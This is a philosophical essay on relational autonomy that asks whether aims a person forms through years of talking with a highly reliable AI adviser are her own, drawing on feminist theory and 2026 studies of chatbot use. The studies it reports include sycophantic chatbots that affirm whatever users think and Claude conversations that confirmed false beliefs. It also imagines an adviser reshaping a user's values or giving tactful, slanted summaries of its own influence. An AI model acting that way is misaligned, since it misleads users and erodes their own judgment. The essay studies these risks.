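# Relational autonomy and aims formed with a superior AI adviser

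## What is relational autonomy, and what case does a superior adviser pose for it?

Autonomy is self-government, which means acting on motives, values and aims that are one's own. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "rule", and the Greeks applied it to cities that governed themselves. According to Lee's *Relational approaches to personal autonomy*, Immanuel Kant later used it to mean acting on a moral law that reason lays down for itself, and from the mid-twentieth century philosophers turned to personal autonomy, or living by one's own preferences. Relational autonomy is a family of views about personal autonomy, developed mainly by feminist philosophers. These views hold that social relationships help to cause autonomy or are part of what it is.

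These philosophers had in mind relationships between human beings, such as marriages, families, and societies that treat some of their members as inferiors. A person's relationship with an AI adviser is another kind. Here, a superior adviser is an AI that is more reliable than the person it advises on the questions she brings to it, including what she will find worthwhile. Someone who talks to such an adviser for years will probably come to want things she would not otherwise have wanted, and she may be very glad of it. Whether she still governs herself depends on what self-government requires, and philosophers disagree about that.

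### Neither self-sufficiency nor being left alone

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sorts the usual conditions of autonomy into two groups. Competency conditions concern abilities such as rational thought and self-control. Authenticity conditions concern whether a person's desires and values are her own, which many philosophers test by asking whether she reflects on them and endorses them. Autonomy differs from freedom because it concerns where a person's desires come from, not whether she can act on them.

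The same entry distinguishes basic autonomy, the minimal status of an adult who can speak for herself, from ideal autonomy, which few people, if any, attain. Basic autonomy matters because others may manage the lives of people who lack it, as parents do with small children. If ordinary adults lost basic autonomy whenever they relied on good advice, a great deal of interference in their lives would be justified.

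On a relational view, a person can depend on others and still be autonomous. Early feminist writers distrusted autonomy because they thought it glorified a man who needs nobody. Marilyn Friedman's example, which Lee retells, is the painter Paul Gauguin, who left his family in Paris to look for subjects in the south of France, Tahiti and Martinique. Admirers saw his leaving as an expression of autonomy and overlooked how much his family's support had made possible. Later feminists still valued autonomy but rejected this picture of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* quotes Jennifer Nedelsky, who held that relationships, including those with parents, teachers and friends, are what enable people to be autonomous. So the mere fact that an aim came out of conversation, as most people's aims do at least in part, cannot count against it.

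Autonomy also takes more than being left alone. In *Feminist innovation in philosophy*, Catriona Mackenzie (2018) argues against what she calls the maximal choice conception, on which people are autonomous so long as nobody restricts their choices. One of her objections is that a person can be dominated without being interfered with, because someone else has a power to interfere that she does not control, and she lives under that threat even if the power is never used. Her other objection is that liberties are worth little without decent options. In some remote Indigenous communities in Australia, she writes, the only general store may charge exorbitant prices for fresh fruit and vegetables, and families live on processed, sugary food. They can't choose a healthy diet, even though nobody forbids it. Mackenzie thinks that when a health initiative led by local communities trucks in subsidised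 fresh food and gets sugary products off the shelves, people gain a choice they had lacked, though a libertarian is likely to see the initiative as paternalism.

### The Deferential Wife

The best-known character in the debate is the Deferential Wife, from Thomas Hill's essay *Servility and self-respect* (1991, first published in 1973). She wears the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants, and moves to a new city for his career, counting her own friendships as insignificant by comparison. He does not defer to her on other matters in return. She tends not to form interests and ideals of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. All this makes her happy and proud.

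Hill asked how servility could be a vice when the servile person sacrifices only her own interests, and he looked for the answer in duties that people owe to themselves. In *Self-respect reconsidered*, Hill (2012) later summarized the fault as a failure to appreciate one's equal basic rights. Other philosophers applied his example to autonomy, where it raised a problem for Harry Frankfurt's influential account, on which a preference is autonomous if the person wholeheartedly identifies with it. Andrea Westlund pointed out that the wife in Hill's example seems to meet this condition, since she shows no ambivalence about her role. Many feminists could not believe that this made her autonomous. Susan Babbitt replied that habitual servility defines this woman's sense of self, and that the concept of autonomy does not apply to a self of that kind. Friedman was more willing to accept the result.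 She held that a woman who chooses subservience because of what she most deeply cares about does choose autonomously, though less so than one who rejects such norms altogether.

*Ghost-Written Lives* helps explain why the disagreement persists. Garnett's version of the story rules out the easy explanations, since nobody threatens the wife and she has not settled for deference as the best of several bad options. If self-government means government by one's true self, she may be governing herself, because her true self may be deferential. If she instead lacks autonomy because her values are false, someone has to explain why governing oneself badly amounts to not governing oneself, when countries often govern themselves badly and are still self-governing.

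Garnett answers by looking at the wife's relationship to her husband. His wanting something is, for her, a weighty reason to do it, whatever it is. A robber's victim is in the same position, except that the robber has to make a threat. The wife is therefore under another person's rule, even though she chose to be. Garnett calls her "autonomously nonautonomous", like a volunteer soldier who has always wanted a life of taking orders. This answer is relational in a strong sense because it attributes her loss of autonomy to the relationship her attitudes create, not to any fault in her reflection. It also depends on her deferring to what he *wants*. Deferring to what someone *knows* is different, and that difference will matter a good deal for AI.

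### Three distinctions

Replies to the Deferential Wife vary along three lines.

On a procedural account, an aim is autonomous if the person formed or endorsed it in the right way, whatever its content. A substantive account includes values in its definition of autonomy, either by ruling out some aims (strong) or by requiring attitudes such as self-respect (weak). Paul Benson describes an eighteen-year-old student who does well and has many friends, yet regularly feels bad about herself because she lacks the right look, and spends a lot of time and money on hair and cosmetics. If she has thought over her pursuit of that look and stands by it, a proceduralist has little objection. A strong substantivist can object to the aim itself, as the product of an oppressive norm. A weak substantivist would ask whether she has a secure sense of her own worth.

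Causal and constitutive views differ over the part that other people and social conditions play in autonomy. A woman might reflect shrewdly on her life but have only one kind of life open to her. On a causal view, her narrow circumstances matter if they dull her reflection; otherwise she may be fully autonomous. On a constitutive view, an adequate range of options is part of what autonomy is, so she lacks it however well she reflects. Marina Oshana reasons this way about a slave who is content to be one. A constitutive view can still be procedural rather than substantive. Westlund's view, for example, makes being disposed to answer to others part of autonomy but rules out no aims.

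A person's autonomy can be local, concerning one choice or aim, or global, an ongoing condition of her life, and she can have one without the other. The standard example is the addicted smoker, who runs her life well but cannot govern herself about cigarettes. Conversely, a person might choose each day's activities with care while someone else could redirect her life at any moment. Garnett addresses this second case in *The Autonomous Life* with an account that is both global and social, on which a person is autonomous to the extent that others would find it difficult to subject her to their wills.

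### Mackenzie's three dimensions

Mackenzie doubts that one definition of autonomy can serve all these purposes. She treats autonomy as both a status that others owe a person and a capacity the person has, and she divides it into three dimensions, each corresponding to a different question.

Self-determination concerns whether a person has the freedom and opportunities to direct her life. It depends on external conditions, namely her liberties, her options and her standing as an equal. Self-governance concerns whether her choices express who she is and what she values. Mackenzie includes in it the skills of reading one's own emotions and imagining other ways to live, which she thinks people develop and exercise only with a good deal of help from others. Self-authorization concerns whether a person regards herself as entitled to decide and speak for herself. This requires self-respect, self-trust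 and a sense of her own worth, and the way other people treat her can damage all three.

The dimensions affect one another, and a person can have more or less of each in different areas of life. Mackenzie (2021), in *Relational autonomy*, offers the scheme as a possible resolution of the dispute between procedural and substantive theories. It lets both sides be partly right, but it does less to settle whether a person's aim is her own when she does well on two dimensions and badly on the third.

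In *Automating Autonomy*, Boro, Lucchini and Lagos (2025) apply the scheme to technology. One of their cases is a chatbot for people with chronic illness. A diabetic patient knows from experience how certain foods affect her energy, but the chatbot's predictions rest on blood glucose alone, so her own knowledge may be given no weight. They conclude that authority over her body passes from her to the system. The argument rests on an imagined patient rather than a measured effect, and it is persuasive partly because the chatbot is a poor judge that ignores relevant evidence. A superior adviser would take her experience into account. If it still weakened her self-authorization, it would be because the adviser was so often right that she stopped treating her own view as important.

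### Nadia and the river valley

Nadia no longer needs paid work. Every day for eight years she has talked with a superior adviser, and she now devotes herself to restoring a river valley. The adviser first suggested the aim. She endorses it. Her situation comes in four variants:

- A: Nadia gives her own reasons for the work when people challenge her, and she has other confidants besides the adviser.
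- B: she refers every challenge back to the adviser.
- C: everything is as in A, but the company running the adviser can change its advice at will.
- D: the adviser is her only confidant.

B and D are otherwise like A. Nadia endorses her aim in all four variants, so anyone who looks only at endorsement has to give the same verdict on each. Mackenzie's questions raise a different doubt about each of B, C and D. In B the doubt is about self-authorization, because Nadia does not speak for herself. In C it is about self-determination, because a company has power over her that she does not control. In D it is about self-governance, because all of Nadia's help comes from one source, which matters if people need others in order to reflect well.

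Garnett warns that deference can be hard to detect. A person may list convincing reasons that do not motivate her, and she may have got them from the person she defers to. This difficulty arises even in A, which stipulates that Nadia's reasons are her own. She learned much of what she knows about the valley from her adviser, so a friend who heard her recite her reasons in one conversation could not tell whether they were her own. Garnett suggests watching over time to see whether her choices respond to the full range of reasons and whether criticism ever influences her.

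Like the Deferential Wife, Nadia is glad to take much of her direction from elsewhere, but the two differ more than they resemble each other. The wife serves her husband's wishes and discounts her own interests, whereas Nadia asks her adviser what would be worth doing with her own life. Nadia is also not oppressed, and relational theorists developed their accounts largely to explain what oppression does to people. Her preferences aren't obviously adaptive either. Jon Elster illustrated adaptive preferences with the fox who stops wanting the grapes he cannot reach, and *Human autonomy at risk* (2024) identifies their formation as a danger from AI that has received much less attention than manipulation. But Nadia has given up nothing that was out of reach, unless one counts the lives her adviser never mentioned. So if she falls short of autonomy, the explanation must be the dependence itself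 or whoever is behind the adviser, rather than poverty or subordination.

### What "superior" does and does not mean

The word "superior" can mean reliability, power and goodwill all at once. A superior adviser is reliable by definition, in that its judgment is right more often than Nadia's on the questions she brings. It can meet that definition whether or not anyone can use it to steer her, and whether or not it aims at her good.

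An example of Garnett's shows that a doctor can have good medical judgment without wishing her patient well. The doctor strongly recommends medicine X. While she is away from her desk, the patient reads an email on her screen revealing that she has a long-standing vendetta against him, wants him to take X because it will harm him, and judges Y best for his condition. If he still trusts her expertise, he should take Y. Patients usually have only the doctor's recommendation, which is a good guide to her judgment only if she is honest and wishes them well. Nadia likewise has only her adviser's advice, and in C the company can make that advice differ from the adviser's judgment, however good that judgment is.

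Power is also separate from superior knowledge. The Deferential Wife's husband need not know better than she does about anything, and in Garnett's version he may be unable to coerce her. Any power he has over her comes from her own disposition to defer. With a superior adviser, reliability can itself become a source of power. The more often the advice has proved right, the further Nadia will go in following it, and the more a company could achieve by altering it. Her trust may leave her exposed to this power even if it is entirely reasonable.

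Garnett's analysis of the Deferential Wife concerns deference to another's will. It does not settle Nadia's case, because when she defers, she defers to a judgment. Garnett allows that deferring to a judgment can also sometimes undermine autonomy, but he leaves the question of when it does to theories of testimony.

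## How far do people already hand personal judgments to AI?

Nadia's eight years with a superior adviser are imaginary, and nobody has used a chatbot for that long. But people already ask AI whether to leave a job or a partner, and in 2026 researchers published some of the first large studies of what people ask for and how they respond to the answers. Earlier research on reliance mostly dealt with tasks such as coding, where researchers can count how often people follow wrong advice. Personal questions seldom have a known correct answer, so the 2026 researchers had to examine how people involve AI in deciding.

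### Asking for a verdict or for help

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. In their terms, a person uses an LLM as an oracle when she asks it for an interpretation, judgment, decision or piece of writing on a personal matter, rather than for material she can use to produce her own. They distinguish four tasks, each with an oracle role for the AI and a non-oracle counterpart.

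| Task | Oracle role | Non-oracle counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: tells the user whether a text message means the sender is upset | Contextualizer: offers several ways to read the message |
| Judging what is right or reasonable | Evaluator: rules on whether a manager's criticism was unfair | Deliberator: explains what might make it fair or unfair |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: sets the user's fitness goals | Strategist: suggests ways to work out fitness goals |
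| Writing | Ghost-writer: composes an email asking for an extension | Editor: tightens an email the user has drafted |

The typology classifies requests by their wording, which is an imperfect guide to what people do with the answers. Someone who asks whether to quit her job may only want to see how she feels about the reply. Cheng and colleagues mention research on coin flips in which people's reactions to the result reflected what they had already preferred. Conversely, suppose Nadia once asked what a person with her interests might do with her time, and the adviser listed five projects, one of them the river valley. That would count as a request to a strategist, not an oracle, but the list could have shaped her life more than a hundred verdicts about emails.

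### What 52 people's chat histories contain

In two public collections of chats, over 90% of requests for an interpretation or a judgment were oracle requests. Requests about what to do or what to write split roughly evenly. People who share their chats publicly may not be typical, so the team also asked volunteers to donate their private histories. Of 932 people who started the screening survey, 139 qualified as regular users of ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters, and 52 completed the study. They contributed 140,834 messages, sent between December 2022 and August 2026. A language model sorted the messages into the eight roles or none, and its labels agreed with those of two human experts about as well as the experts' labels agreed with each other.

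Among the personal questions, the share of oracle requests rose over the period, with a correlation with time of 0.80 (1 would mean a perfectly straight rise). Requests for the AI to decide or to interpret became more common, while requests for help with strategy became rarer.

The figure of 0.80 is less impressive than it sounds because it covers only the donors' personal questions. As a share of all their messages, oracle requests rose from 7.3% to 13.0%, a trend too weak to rule out chance (r = 0.42, p = 0.11). The earliest three months also contain only 82 messages from three donors, compared with 23,714 messages from all 52 in the latest period, so some of the rise may reflect who was using chatbots at the time. Some may also reflect changes in the chatbots.

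In the last two years of data, which allowed a comparison between topics, the odds that a donor's message about work or study asked the AI to make a decision for them rose by about 35% a year. Messages about relationships showed no clear change in how often they asked for a decision, although requests for a judgment became more common in both topics.

Even a steep rise would not show that AI was forming anyone's aims, because a person can ask what to do each evening, follow the answer every time, and keep all the aims she started with. Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether the donors followed the answers or whether their beliefs changed as a result.

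### People misjudge their own use

Before the donors saw the analysis, they ranked the ways they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent use. In their combined rankings, asking the AI to decide came fourth, but it was the most frequent use in the messages. Asking it to lay out considerations came second in the rankings but second to last in the messages.

Two-thirds of the donors expressed surprise at their results. One wondered, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" Another attributed the habit to doubting themselves a lot. Asked about their ideal level of AI use, 23 said they used it more than they would like, 25 said about the right amount, and 4 said less. That question was about AI use in general, and the donors answered it just after reading a report that may have unsettled them. Nineteen said they intended to rely less on AI as an oracle,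 but nobody checked whether they did. Most donors still wanted some direction from AI. An equal balance between direction and support for their own judgment was preferred by 24, while 22 leaned towards being helped to reach their own conclusion and 6 towards being told what to do.

These mistakes raise a difficulty for any view on which a person is autonomous as long as she reflects on how she lives and approves of it. A donor might sincerely approve of using AI to think through her options when she mostly asks it to choose, in which case she would be approving of a habit she doesn't have.

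### Do people ask more of an AI than of a person?

Cheng and colleagues ran an experiment in which 520 people discussed a decision they were facing, such as whether to take a job offer or get back in touch with a friend. About half knew they were talking to an AI. The others were also talking to an AI but believed it was another participant. Among those who knew, 20.0% of messages were oracle requests, compared with 11.1% among the others. Of those who knew, 65.4% made at least one such request, compared with 51.2% of the others.

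People asked for more verdicts when the AI answered as itself than when it played a human, but this does not necessarily mean that they regard AI as more of an authority. The two groups' first messages did not differ significantly (29.7% and 26.4% were oracle requests), so most of the gap appeared after the AI began to reply. An AI playing a human writes differently from an AI answering as itself, and its style may have discouraged people from asking for verdicts. The two groups also changed their minds about their decisions by the same amount on average.

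The team then looked at an existing three-week study of 1,015 people, which suggests that an AI's manner affects how often people make oracle requests. Each person was randomly assigned a sycophantic chatbot, which affirmed whatever the user thought; a challenging one, which contradicted the user; or a balanced one. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot and 5.5% to the challenging one, compared with 4.4% to the balanced one. They also became more common with the sycophantic chatbot over the three weeks, mainly because people increasingly asked it to interpret themselves and others.

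A difference of one percentage point is small, and three weeks is a short time. But because the assignment was random, the difference is good evidence that the habit of asking for verdicts depends partly on how the AI behaves. This fits the relational view that how people make up their minds develops within their relationships. It also means a company could make its users more or less deferential without intending to.

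### Deference without disempowerment

Asking an AI for a verdict can be harmless, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried to identify the conversations in which it might do harm. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her values, or her actions do not fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might wrongly convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might leave her factual beliefs unchanged but press her into ranking economic needs above a forest she cares about. Or she might understand the facts and care about the forest, but let the AI draft a public comment that fails to express her position.

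Sharma and colleagues deliberately leave deference out of this definition. Children rightly defer to their parents, patients are usually right to treat doctors as authorities, and some adults choose relationships in which they give up authority. Sharma and colleagues hold that deference disempowers people only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic value judgments or actions that conflict with their values. They treat lost skills similarly, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered.

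A transcript rarely reveals what a person's values are. The team therefore measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to one of these results. They had a language model rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, from one week in December 2025. Anthropic, which employs two of the paper's four authors, published these approximate rates:

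| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion: the AI confirms or supplies false beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion: the user delegates moral judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion: the user delegates decisions that depend on her values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Action distortion potential counts as severe when the user outsources many decisions in different parts of her life. These conversations were rare, and they probably come closest to a life run on advice. But the rates are per conversation, and a daily user has hundreds of conversations a year, so they don't measure how many people live this way. The ratings are also rough. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, which is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels.

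About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with roughly 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software development.

Most of the people in the flagged conversations asked Claude what to do, or whether they were in the wrong, and usually accepted the answer without much resistance. Anthropic describes this as people voluntarily giving up their judgment, with Claude going along. Most people do not seem to use Claude this way, however. Anthropic later gave a Stanford University group access to aggregated data on roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. In nearly three-quarters of them the user set the direction, and users usually adapted what Claude produced. But the group was studying how people work with AI, and someone who directs Claude closely when writing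 a report may defer to it more about their marriage.

### Approval and regret

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest topics. The researchers could not tell whether this happened because users, Claude or the mix of people leaving ratings had changed.

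Users rated conversations lower when there were signs that they had acted or judged against their own values. Some had sent messages drafted by Claude to partners, former partners or relatives, and came back upset. They wrote things like "It wasn't me", or that they should have listened to their intuition. They were upset that the message was not their own, though often it had also not worked. In the main sample, signs of actions against the user's values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600. By contrast, people who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them mostly showed no regret and kept rating their conversations highly.

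So a thumbs up is poor evidence that a person would stand by what she has done. The count of regrets is hardly better, because it includes only people who returned to the same conversation to express them. The researchers could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next, so they would miss someone who came to regret a decision, or to be grateful for it, a year later. If Nadia now endorses an aim her adviser suggested eight years ago, the original transcript could not have shown that she would.

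Another problem with the definition is that it compares Nadia's judgments and actions with her values, which her adviser may have helped to form. The longer it has done so, the less the comparison can reveal about whether she is disempowered. If her beliefs about the valley are accurate and her work on it fits her values, she seems not to be disempowered under the definition, even in B, where she refers every challenge back to the adviser. Sharma and colleagues do say that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an AI which substitutes its own value judgments for a user's risks disempowering her even if it means well. But their measure is much less useful for someone whose values took shape in the conversation than for someone who arrives with her own and might be led away from them.

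### Following the advice or weighing the reasons

A person might accept advice because the adviser said so, or because they thought through the reasons and found them convincing. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tried to tell these apart in three experiments with British participants. Participants rated what should be done in everyday dilemmas on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online.

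The first experiment, with 189 people, varied whether the advice favored the selfish or the altruistic option and whether it supposedly came from ChatGPT or from a human with a doctorate in philosophy. An AI had written all of the advice. Answers differed by about 13 points depending on which option the advice favored. The supposed source made no detectable difference, even though participants rated the human as more reliable.

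In the second, 490 people responded to a dilemma, tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, and then responded again after reading its advice on the dilemma. For half of them, the researchers had instructed AdviceAI to give useless answers during the tryout. It told one person with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy at least three kinds of potted plant. These participants rated AdviceAI as much less trustworthy, but they still moved towards its sensible-sounding advice on the dilemma about as much as people who had seen only good answers.

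This might mean that participants were judging the advice on its merits. The third experiment, with 663 people, tested that explanation. AdviceAI always recommended the selfish option, with good reasons, absurd reasons (such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated), or no reasons, only a restatement of the dilemma. Absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points away from the advice. Good reasons worked no better than none, and across those two groups the average answer moved about 8 points towards selfishness. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that seems good enough and check it only for obvious faults.

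That conclusion is plausible but goes a little beyond the result. The restated dilemma still mentioned that the laptop would sell for $100 more online, which is the main reason to break the promise, so the recommendation may have prompted some participants to reconsider a reason they already had. Participants also gave the AI's opinion some weight without letting it replace their own, since their views shifted only modestly and both groups still favored the altruistic option on average afterwards.

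People making financial choices seem to follow AI advice only in part. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 South Korean employees could revise a pension portfolio after an AI recommended changes. Those who revised it typically made only about half of the recommended adjustment. People may follow personal advice more closely. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Luettgau and colleagues found that people who discussed their health, careers or relationships with an AI for 20 minutes reported following its advice.

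People's accounts of why they changed their minds were again unreliable. Participants who read good reasons said they had rethought their answers more than those who read none, but their answers had not changed any more. This gives some experimental support to Garnett's warning that a person may list convincing reasons that do not motivate her. If Nadia says the reasons for restoring the valley persuaded her, she may sincerely be mistaken about what changed her mind.

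People care about reasons when they choose an adviser. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and offered each of them three AI advisers. The first used the person's own values to argue for the option those values seemed to favor. The second recommended the same option for reasons the person cared less about. The third used the person's values to argue for the opposite option. When people chose which adviser to ask, they picked the third most often, in 40% of choices. Perhaps they wanted an adviser who shared their concerns but might show them something new.

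Participants were warier of letting an AI act for them than of consulting one. When Park and colleagues described new tasks, 12% of choices were to consult none of the advisers, but 38% were to let none of them act for the person. The tasks were hypothetical, and a preference about whom to consult does not show what a person will do with the advice.

Neither they nor the British participants had a superior adviser. AdviceAI ran on a 2024 model that argued for whichever option the researchers chose, and the experiments did not establish which option was right. AdviceAI's record had troublingly little influence. Nadia's trust in her adviser may be reasonable because the adviser is reliable, but if she would trust a bad adviser just as much, she is lucky to have a good one. But a few exchanges are a short record, and nobody has yet tested whether people who have lived with an adviser's advice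 for years become better at telling when to follow it.

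## Does it matter what the aims are, or only how they were formed?

Suppose Nadia's adviser is as reliable as she thinks, and restoring the river valley is a good way to spend her life. A proceduralist would still want to know how she came to hold the aim before calling it her own. A strong substantivist would look at the aim itself and find nothing demeaning in it. The two sides developed their views by arguing about women who embraced subordinate roles, where the suspect influence was a bad one. Nadia's case is awkward for both sides because her adviser has given her good advice.

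### Endorsement, skills and history

Marilyn Friedman argues that a person is autonomous when she acts on desires she has endorsed after reflection. Reflection may lead her to commit to a desire wholeheartedly, reject it, or feel half-hearted about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Friedman thinks this reflection need not be conscious and can include emotion and imagination. A woman might stay with an abusive husband because of her religious beliefs about marriage. Coercion makes her reflections a less reliable guide to what she really cares about, but if she does care most about those religious norms, her choice still meets Friedman's threshold for autonomy, though Friedman considers it less autonomous than refusing such norms.

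In variant A, where Nadia has reasons of her own and other confidants, her aim passes easily. Her adviser could even have improved her reflection, for example by noticing that she talked about the fish with delight and the fundraising with dread, and asking what she made of that. If it had instead told her that she cared about the valley more than anything else, that might have been true, and she might have believed it, but believing she was committed to something is different from committing herself to it.

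In her chapter of Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014), Diana Meyers lists seven sets of skills that reflection takes: introspection, communication, memory, imagination, reasoning, looking after oneself through setbacks, and the willpower to resist convention and stick to one's goals. People use them to discover what they are like, define who they want to be, and direct their lives accordingly. Communication skills include benefiting from other people's advice, so Meyers does not object to Nadia's consulting an adviser in itself. She would want to know which of these skills Nadia still uses when she does.

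Meyers praises education programmes about female genital cutting, including one that invited women to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but not their culture. Nadia's adviser could likewise have asked her to imagine an ordinary day in each of five possible lives. If it instead predicted how satisfied she would be with each life, and she chose the one with the highest prediction, it did the imagining for her.

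People who leave a skill to an AI may lack it when they need it. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes an experiment in which students reviewed one another's work with prompts from an AI. Once the prompts stopped, the students' comments became shorter and more generic. The experiment did not measure long-term effects, and commenting on a classmate's work is very different from choosing how to live. Buijsman and colleagues also think that some lost skills don't matter. A programmer who can no longer write code alone may have lost nothing important if she does it better with help. They consider losing control over one's values much more serious.

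Meyers's account suggests why, since it holds that a person's authentic self emerges as they reflect, deliberate and act. Some self-knowledge is like the answer to a sum, which is settled before a calculator finds it, and Nadia's adviser may well have known before she did that she would be happier outdoors. But suppose she would have found teaching music just as worthwhile as restoring the valley. Then there may have been no fact about which was the real Nadia for the adviser to report, and if it picked one for her, it was deciding who she would become.

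Meyers also warns that people can have all these skills and never apply them to their own lives. A woman might be resourceful and tenacious in raising perfect children or writing great novels by other people's standards, without ever considering whether her life expresses her own desires and values. Nadia could run the restoration superbly and never consider this either. She would then have what Meyers calls episodic autonomy, the ability to decide well in particular situations, but not programmatic autonomy, the ability to decide the major questions of her life.

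John Christman asks whether a person feels alienated from an aim when she reflects on how she came to have it. Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, illustrates Christman's test with Hanna and Peter, who are both fiercely competitive and may have had much the same upbringing. When they reflect on how they became competitive, Peter feels alienated from the trait and Hanna doesn't, so only Hanna is autonomous with respect to it. Christman adds two safeguards. The person's ability to reflect must not have been damaged, as it might be by a lack of education or punishment for curiosity. One check on this is whether she can realistically imagine choosing otherwise. Her acceptance must also be robust, meaning she would reach the same result in a variety of circumstances.

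Christman's test has the advantage that the reflection can be hypothetical. Christman would ask how the chat donors who misjudged how they used AI would feel about their habits if they knew the truth. Nadia's adviser could help her with this more than any human mentor, because it could show her the conversation in which it suggested the valley, along with the other projects it mentioned that day. But it could also tell her what happened in its own words, and a tactful summary might leave her content with an aim that the full record would have put her off.

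### Judging by borrowed standards

Paul Benson objected that some influences go too deep for Christman's test to detect. His example was a student who spends a lot of time and money on her looks. She has absorbed the idea that appearance is part of a person's worth. If someone explained how she came to absorb it, she might feel no resistance, because she would judge the explanation by that same idea. In Veltman and Piper's collection, Natalie Stoljar makes a similar point about young women who adopt traditional female roles. They would no doubt think it proper that their mothers taught them to.

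Suppose Nadia also got from her adviser the belief that a worthwhile project is one that will outlast her. When she asks herself whether the valley is worth her time, she finds that it is, but by that standard she could hardly have found otherwise. Her other confidants may not help much if she weighs their objections by the same standard.

This can't mean that every standard a person learned from someone else is suspect, since she would then have none left. A proceduralist can therefore reply that an influence matters only if it impaired her reflection, whatever its source. On this view, one would want to know whether Nadia has met other ideas of a good life, such as a life spent mostly with friends, and could take them seriously.

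Christman offers another reply by comparing four women. Accidents disabled both Abby, a keen runner, and Bernice. Abby now lives for her writing and seldom thinks about marathons, while Bernice remains bitter. Kaew and Irina are both trapped in sex work, which Kaew has come to accept and Irina has not. Christman expects most people to judge that Abby and Irina keep some autonomy and that Bernice and Kaew have lost it. If so, adapting to circumstances can either preserve autonomy or destroy it. He concludes that autonomy depends on whether a woman can see the person she is when she acts as someone worth being. Abby can do so as a writer and Irina as a survivor. The verdict on Bernice seems harsh, since people can run their lives competently while hating them. Nadia, who is proud of her work, would do well on this test, but so might Benson's student on a day when she was pleased with how she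 looked.

Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, defends the procedural approach by looking at a person's competence and reflection over time, from the origins of a choice into the person's future. Looking at only one moment may miss an oppressive influence that becomes visible over a longer period. On her view, people can autonomously defer to someone else if they were competent and authorized the choice when they began to defer, or if they are competent and authorize it as they continue. Requiring only one of these conditions seems too permissive for Nadia's case, because one careful decision to trust an adviser could then count as authorizing every aim she took from it in the next eight years, including those she could no longer reconsider.

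Stoljar thinks proceduralists give up their neutrality when they appeal to impaired reflection. To say that something distorted a woman's reflection, they have to say what education and what alternatives she should have had, and that requires moral judgment. Stoljar seems to be right, but proceduralists can still be neutral about what people choose. Meyers distinguishes between using values to describe how people choose autonomously, which she thinks every credible theory probably does, and using values to restrict what they may choose. A proceduralist can hold that Nadia ought to have heard about several ideas of a good life without holding that she ought to have picked any one of them.

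### Accounts that rule out aims

Stoljar starts from what she calls the feminist intuition, that preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous. Meyers points out that Stoljar states this intuition in a stronger and a weaker form. In the stronger form, a woman who follows such a norm is never autonomous in doing so. Elsewhere Stoljar writes of women whom these norms *overly* influence, which might allow that a woman is autonomous if she conforms only a little, or mainly for reasons of her own. Stoljar still believes that explaining the intuition takes a substantive theory, but she no longer thinks the theory must forbid particular preferences.

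Thomas Hill thinks the Deferential Wife makes a moral mistake. Susan Babbitt thinks the wife is mistaken about her own interests, and that she would still choose deference even with full information and a vivid sense of the consequences. On Babbitt's view, she would first need a conversion, a change in her sense of self that reasoning could not produce.

A superior adviser poses a problem for Babbitt. Meyers objects that conversion can just as easily turn someone into the mindless follower of a cult, so Babbitt must either explain whom to trust with it or leave autonomy to luck. An adviser that reliably knows what is good for people seems ideal for the role, but if it remade the wife's values by means she neither understood nor agreed to, she would differ from the cult's recruit mainly in that the result was better. Babbitt herself accepts that an involuntary transformation can destroy autonomy.

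Proceduralists also have a practical worry. Walsh argues that if some choices count as nonautonomous whatever the chooser thinks, paternalists have an opening to interfere with them. A superior adviser could itself be the paternalist. It might correctly judge that one of Nadia's aims was servile and try to change it in the name of her autonomy.

Benson's later, weakly substantive account requires only that a person regard herself as competent and worthy to answer for what she does.

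### Restoring the valley or pleasing the adviser

Nadia's eight years of conversation, with the same care and honesty from her adviser, could instead have left her with the aim of living to please the adviser. She could endorse this aim and not feel alienated from it. Some of the accounts would distinguish it from her aim of restoring the valley, and others would not.

| Account | Restoring the valley | Living to please the adviser |
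|---|---|---|
| Friedman | Autonomous | Autonomous if it reflects what she most cares about, but less so |
| Meyers | Autonomous if she used her own skills in choosing it | The same |
| Christman | Autonomous if she would accept its history and her reflection is sound | The same |
| Stoljar's intuition, if one extends it from femininity to subservience of any kind | Not ruled out | Not autonomous |
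| Hill | Not ruled out | Not autonomous if she treats herself as less than an equal |
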